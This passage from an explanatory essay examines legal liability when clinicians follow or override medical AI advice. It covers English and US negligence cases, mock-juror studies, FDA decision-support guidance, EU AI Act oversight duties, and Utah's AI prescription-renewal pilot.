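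Sometimes the evidence is missing because the defendant didn't keep it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels as it should have. The court judged the worker's evidence generously and the employer's critically, because the employer had caused the lack of evidence. Berz and the taskforce both think courts could treat AI records similarly. If a hospital deleted system outputs it had a duty to keep, a judge might be reluctant to believe its claim that the system had found nothing.

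The principle has limits. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, there had been no duty to preserve a missing call log, and the court refused to hold its absence against the defendant. Berz concludes from the cases that the principle applies only if the evidence is missing because of a breach of duty and that duty existed to protect against this kind of gap.

She also suggests that people who use a black box shouldn't be allowed to hide behind its opacity. That goes further than her conditions support. If a hospital kept every scan, output and note, but nobody could say why the system missed the tumour, the hospital hasn't failed to preserve anything. A court could reasonably ask why it bought a system that nobody could explain, but shouldn't infer from the opacity alone that somebody was careless.

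Berz notes that the EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but a missed cancer may take years to come to light. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used one, what they typed, how the answer applied to the patient and why they agreed with it. The last item is useful because clinicians then have to justify agreeing with the system as well as disagreeing with it.

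### When the doctor was reasonable and the system was wrong

A doctor may use an endorsed system properly, check its output as well as anyone could, and still harm a patient because the output was wrong. Clyde & Co expect her to argue that she breached no duty. Under ordinary negligence principles she should win, and the patient would then have to seek compensation from someone else.

The hospital is one possible defendant. The taskforce holds that an NHS trust has a non-delegable duty to its patients, meaning that the trust remains responsible even if it hands the work to someone else. A trust that uses an AI diagnostic tool can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, though it may be able to recover the money from the developer afterwards. The developer might also owe the patient a duty directly. Mandagere gives the taskforce's example of a developer that knew, or should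 have known, that its system was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. It seems sensible to put the burden on the developer in that case, because it makes less sense to blame a radiologist for an error the harder it is to spot.

A patient may have more trouble bringing a product liability claim, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written with physical goods in mind. According to Clyde & Co, scanning equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, plans to consult on changing the definition of a product.

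Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, are more pessimistic, arguing that courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by defective software. The taskforce's view of NHS trusts makes that less likely, at least for hospital doctors, but a court could still blame the last person to check.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, show how a hospital could create this danger. The hospital brings in a system that outperforms its doctors and asks them only to review its outputs. Because reviewing is quicker than examining, it gives each doctor more patients, until they only have time to approve. If the system then makes a mistake, the doctor who was formally in charge takes the blame, becoming what Elish and Hwang called a "liability sponge". A court could avoid that result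 by considering how much time the hospital gave the doctor for each case.

Chinese law also generally requires fault, and one case suggests how easily a court can overlook a machine's role in harming a patient. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, describes a patient who died of complications after robot-assisted surgery for rectal cancer in 2023. The court relied on a forensic assessment of the hospital's care and held the hospital liable for half the damages, but didn't examine whether the robot had contributed. The case is little evidence about reliance on AI because it concerned a surgical robot, not diagnostic advice.

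### Following and rejecting advice before an American jury

In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, after hearing experts hired by each side. American scholars have made opposite predictions about how this will affect medical AI.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a hospital AI system that recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system may recommend the standard dose or an unusual one, the advice may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or reject it. The patient has no claim unless she is harmed. If she is, they think current law favours a doctor who gave standard care, whatever the system advised. Doctors would then take a legal risk whenever they followed unusual advice, however good it was, and would be safest using AI to confirm what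 they already planned.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, expected pressure in the other direction. They wrote that once machines are demonstrably superior at some kinds of diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology", and they warned that this could push doctors out of the loop. If a hospital risks a lawsuit every time one of its doctors wrongly overrules a better system, it has less reason to pay for the doctor's opinion.

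Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the chemotherapy scenarios on potential jurors. They recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 of them, excluding the rest mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each person read one version of the scenario. In every version, the standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks, the unusual dose was 4,500 mg, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

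*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. The researchers also ran it with 248 German physicians, because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table compares the average ratings with the result that Price, Gerke and Cohen would expect. A higher rating means the doctor seemed more reasonable.

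| What the doctor did | Liable under current law? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice that was wrong | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Followed unusual advice that was wrong | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice that was right | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice that was right | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

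(The article gives the second German figure as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics imply 6.07.)

Contrary to what Price, Gerke and Cohen feared, the jurors in 2020 thought slightly better of the doctor who had followed unusual advice than of the one who had rejected it and given the standard dose. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for doctors who gave the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68.

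By 2023 the order was the same, but the system's agreement added only 0.42 points to US adults' ratings, about a third as much as before. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a successful replication, which is fair for the pattern, but the pressure to agree looks much weaker. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two online samples may have differed in other ways.

The German physicians were more lenient overall and thought it just as reasonable to follow unusual advice as standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that these physicians, like the Americans, cared about both the advice and the standard of care. The figures fit about as well with a simpler reading, in which the physicians mostly cared whether the doctor had followed the AI, and a sample of 248 is too small to tell which is right. The 1,358 German laypeople in the study gave their highest rating, 5.24,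 to the doctor who followed standard advice, and ratings between 4.73 and 4.94 to the other three.

The participants did not sit through a trial, hear experts or deliberate, and a rating of 4.74 is not a verdict. Every group in 2023 rated every doctor above the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants would have found for the doctor whatever she did.

### Radiologists who miss what the system found

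The chemotherapy cases concern treatment, where both choices can look defensible. A missed finding is harder to defend, because jurors can be told that the AI detected it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. Each participant read about two radiologists facing lawsuits, one who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another who had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while four other groups got different information about an AI system.

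Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also found nothing than if it had flagged the abnormality, according to Penn State's summary of the work. Brown University warns that a radiologist who misses something AI found could be worse off than one who had no AI. A hospital that installs AI therefore gives its patients' lawyers new evidence, some of which will be AI findings that were right by luck.

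Participants were less inclined to blame the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong. They should be, because if 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one hasn't ignored a reliable warning. A juror who hears only that "the AI caught it" will think that she has. Defence lawyers will need error rates for cases like the one in dispute, so hospitals have another reason to record what happens when a doctor's judgment differs from the AI's output.

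The order in which a radiologist works may also affect liability. In a second experiment, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* explains that one group was told the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, while the other was told the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors perceived less liability when the radiologist had read the scan twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether this would also help when it is the AI that misses something. Reading first also keeps the radiologist's opinion independent, so the law and good judgement seem to favour the same practice here.

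### Calibrated trust or defensive agreement

In principle, English law gives doctors ample room to calibrate their trust in AI. *Bolam* protects a doctor who follows a well-tested system or overrides it for a sound clinical reason, but a doctor who does either without thinking can be found negligent under *Bolitho*. English judges decide these cases with the help of experts, so the American experiments are only an indirect guide to how they would rule. The German physicians are a closer comparison, and they too thought it more reasonable to follow standard advice than to reject it.

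A modest bias of this kind can change what a doctor does. Suppose she disagrees with a system about a treatment and is 70% sure that she is right. Assume that either mistake would harm the patient and lead to a claim, and that she would have a 60% chance of losing in court if she wrongly overrode the system and a 20% chance if she wrongly followed it. Overriding then carries an 18% risk of liability (30% of 60%) and following a 14% risk (70% of 20%). The law makes following the system safer for her, even though it is more than twice as likely as overriding to harm her patient. Overriding would carry the lower risk of liability only if she were more than 75% sure that she was right.

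Those percentages are invented, and real ones would vary with the case and the country. But the experiments give some reason to think that liability now pushes doctors to agree with the system to protect themselves, especially when it recommends standard care or flags an abnormality. The harm depends on what they agree with. A doctor who gives in to a false alarm will usually order an unnecessary test. Agreeing with a false all-clear is far more dangerous, and in that case the system's agreement also gives her an excuse.

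## What regulators and professional bodies now require

After a patient is harmed, a court decides what the doctor should have done. Regulators and legislators can set limits beforehand by deciding which systems companies may sell, who must check them and which decisions a machine may make alone. Most of the limits in place at the end of 2026 bind software makers, hospitals or insurers rather than clinicians.

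### Which decision support the FDA oversees

A 2016 US law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device, which frees its makers from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion, though the guidance isn't legally binding. Software escapes the rules only if it meets four criteria:

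1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations to consider, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis of a recommendation for herself, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

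The lesion classifier fails the first criterion because the FDA counts even an ordinary photograph of skin as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose. The classifier is therefore a device, however clear its explanations are. If the doctor instead typed in "irregular border, 7 mm across, growing for a month" and the software matched her description to a guideline, the software could fall outside the definition of a device.

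The fourth criterion makes the clinician's own judgement part of the legal test. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by describing which patients the software is for, what information it needs, and how developers built and tested it. They should also report the results, including any groups of patients for whom its performance varied or was not tested. This is much of what the English midwife wanted when she asked under what circumstances a system works. These details are mostly evidence of reliability, although the FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. A complex or proprietary model can apparently qualify if its maker supplies enough of this background.

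Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the FDA thinks clinicians are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives pairs of examples that show where the agency sets its limits.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA oversees it as a device |
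|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease or stroke | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection |

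The FDA also treats a sepsis alarm as a device, because the alarm supports time-critical decisions. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", and the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

It makes sense to scrutinise software most closely when clinicians are least able to check it, but this approach assumes that clinicians who can check it will catch its mistakes. The physicians who used CORA could see its sources and still accepted about a third of its wrong advice. The fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and the FDA suggests only that developers may "in some cases" need to test its usability. A developer could therefore meet the criterion without showing that clinicians catch the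 software's mistakes.

The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt from the device rules. According to Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026), critics objected that this forced developers to invent options where clinical guidelines pointed to one treatment. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

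That proviso could be hard to apply. Dr Parker and the system disagreed about whether a full dose of blood thinners was the only appropriate option for her patient. Giving up the list may do little harm in itself, though. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses repeated the AI's mistakes more often than those who saw one.

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without seeking public comment.

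These rules suit language models poorly, because nobody can test every question a doctor might type. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, but the agency says the paper does not commit it to anything. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering two scales of risk. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do.

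The FDA is also considering testing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors. A system would first have to pass standard tests of knowledge, safety and communication. Its maker would then have to show that it works in realistic conditions, perhaps by running it silently alongside clinicians or testing it with actors playing patients. Such trials would be better evidence than an exam score alone. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments.

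### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight more directly. It puts duties on a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and on its deployer, usually the hospital that uses it. A GP who runs her own practice could be a deployer too. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that the people who oversee it can:

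- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals must also monitor the system and suspend its use if following the instructions might put patients at serious risk.

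The duty to provide support and authority is the more promising part. A radiologist who has 20 seconds for each scan, or who must justify every disagreement to her manager, has neither. Awareness of automation bias is probably a weaker safeguard, because planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Pakistan.

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, argues that if a clinician has already deferred to the AI, her explanation to the patient may only repeat the AI's conclusion. Ankolekar also writes that the EU AI Act requires deployers to give patients meaningful explanations. This is doubtful for many medical devices, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency calls. A lesion classifier is instead high-risk as a medical device under Annex I.

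EU data-protection law offers patients some help, but its safeguards apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that a doctor's involvement, which is meant to protect the patient, may therefore weaken the patient's claim to an explanation.

None of the oversight duties applies to AI medical devices yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for what it calls stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

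The later date applies to an app that only analyses photographs of moles, even though it might sound like a stand-alone system. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the category for regulated products includes AI that is itself the product.

Sources disagree about how long the delay is. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* counts from August 2026, which was the Act's general starting date. The original Act gave AI in regulated products until August 2027 to comply, so the delay is one year, as a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL shows.

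The Omnibus leaves the EU's medical device regulations in force. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that machinery makers, unlike device makers, received an exemption from applying the AI Act directly. Device makers will have to satisfy both sets of rules, although Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

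### Permission to work without a clinician

The retinopathy device that the FDA approved in 2018 is only for adults with diabetes who have no existing diagnosis of retinopathy. It gives one of two results: see an eye specialist, or repeat the test in 12 months. In its trial, the device exceeded the required 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity but missed about one in eight of the patients it should have referred. A patient it misses should have another test a year later, so the mistake is less dangerous than a missed melanoma.

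NICE's recommendation on DERM goes further, because the system can discharge a patient whose lesion might be cancer. The recommendation is conditional and lasts three years, though Kerasidou and Kerasidou call it an approval. NICE wants a dermatologist to review patients with the two darkest skin types, which could supply some of the missing evidence because both DERM and a dermatologist would assess them. DERM can discharge other patients without this review.

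Utah has allowed AI to do something closer to treatment, renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions in a pilot with the company Doctronic. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, the patient picks a drug that a clinician has already prescribed and answers questions about her health. The AI then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI handles that class alone.

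Doctronic's initial evidence was its own review of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its AI matched physicians' treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure tablet.

Utah has since published five months of results from the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, which are converted below to numbers per 1,000 requests.

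| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information first |
| Referred the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, finding the AI too cautious |

The 65 renewals are the most important figure because, if the AI had been working alone, they would have gone to the pharmacy before anyone obtained the information the physician wanted, such as a laboratory result. Many would probably have been harmless. But the physicians were checking a recommendation the AI had already made, from information it had gathered, so they may also have agreed too easily. The figures measure agreement and don't show whether any patient was better or worse off.

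Reviewing 250 renewals also cannot rule out a rare but serious error. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 500, there is about a 61% chance that the first 250 will contain none. Utah also planned to track delays, patient satisfaction and unnecessary emergency visits, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history*. Emergency visits would be the most useful measure if researchers compare these patients with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

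In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. It objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and that renewing a prescription involves checking for side effects and adjusting doses. Utah's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and that the AI may not change a treatment or start a new one. That answers the immediate worry about safety, but physicians review every recommendation only in the pilot's first phase.

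It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, but TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about how accountable the company would be if a patient is injured. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool substantially after it passes its first review. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a system for licensing AI. A licence could specify which changes require a new test.

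The programme has grown anyway. By October, Utah had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Professional guidance and state laws

Professional bodies mostly leave responsibility with the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who follows AI advice should be able to give a rationale for doing so. Following the advice without one might fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. It isn't clear whether "the system is more accurate than I am" would be a sufficient rationale. If it isn't, a doctor could be criticized for doing what Bjerring and Busch think she ought to do. In Britain, the General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions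 they make with AI.

For autonomous systems, by contrast, the American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers should accept liability for failures and carry insurance against that liability. The AMA has an obvious interest in this policy because it represents doctors, but the policy is fair if no doctor reviewed the case. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected to Utah's pilot, arguing that using AI without a physician's input puts patients and clinicians at serious risk.

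US states have been more willing to set limits by law, but their disclosure laws differ on whether a doctor's review makes disclosure unnecessary. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis both to review the records it creates and to tell the patient they used it. The Texas law gives patients more information, but Hatherley argues that learning only that a doctor used AI may not help them much.

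Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but the AI may not conduct therapy with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and a therapist must review any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada passed similar restrictions that year. These bans apply regardless of how well a chatbot performs, so if a trial found that one helped patients as much as a therapist did, legislators would still have to change the law before anyone could offer it as therapy.

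Other laws protect patients by limiting how far insurers can rely on AI. In California, an insurer may use AI to help review requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse one as medically unnecessary, and they must consider the patient's own history. The rule deliberately restricts only refusals, which is sensible where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. But it doesn't guarantee a thorough review, because a doctor may still spend only a minute on each refusal.

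California's 2026 law protects treating clinicians' independent judgement in roughly the same way that the insurance law protects the judgement of insurers' reviewers. With both laws, the state assumes that professionals who are free to disagree will use that freedom well.

### What the rules assume about clinicians

The instruments make very different assumptions about what a clinician can do, and few of them come with evidence that the assumption is right.

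| Instrument | What clinicians must be able to do | Who answers for an error | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's test for decision support | Review the basis of advice when they have time | Left to negligence and product law | The test itself doesn't require proof that clinicians catch errors |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Notice their own over-reliance and override mistakes | Provider and hospital for breaking the Act, with patients' claims left mostly to other laws | Nothing can be measured for AI medical devices until the duties apply |
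| FDA's approval for eye screening | Take usable photographs and act on a referral | The developer, under the AMA's policy | A trial measured accuracy, not loss of sight |
| NICE on DERM | Judge lesions on the darkest skin more safely than DERM alone | The maker and the hospital, if they accept responsibility | Researchers have three years to gather evidence |
| Utah's pilot | Catch unsafe renewals at first, then handle referred cases | Doctronic has insurance, but its contract is unclear | Agreement rates, not patients' health |
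| State laws on therapy and insurers | Make the decision themselves | The professional, and the company that breaks the law | A signature proves compliance but not careful review |

The rules for eye screening and for patients whom DERM discharges on its own depend least on clinicians' ability to detect errors, and they require the most evidence about the system itself. This is a reasonable trade-off, given how often clinicians in experiments accept wrong advice and reject good advice. The EU's approach is riskier, because a hospital could train its staff and give them the authority to override a system, and they could still seldom notice its mistakes.

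Nothing in the FDA's guidance, the AI Act, NICE's recommendation or Utah's pilot obliges a clinician to use AI or accept its output. A strict duty to follow AI would also be hard to reconcile with some of these rules. Decision support is exempt from the FDA's device rules partly because clinicians are not supposed to rely primarily on it, so its maker could hardly sell it as something they must obey. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a European hospital that ordered its doctors to accept every output would deny them the authority to override the AI that they are meant to have under Article 26.
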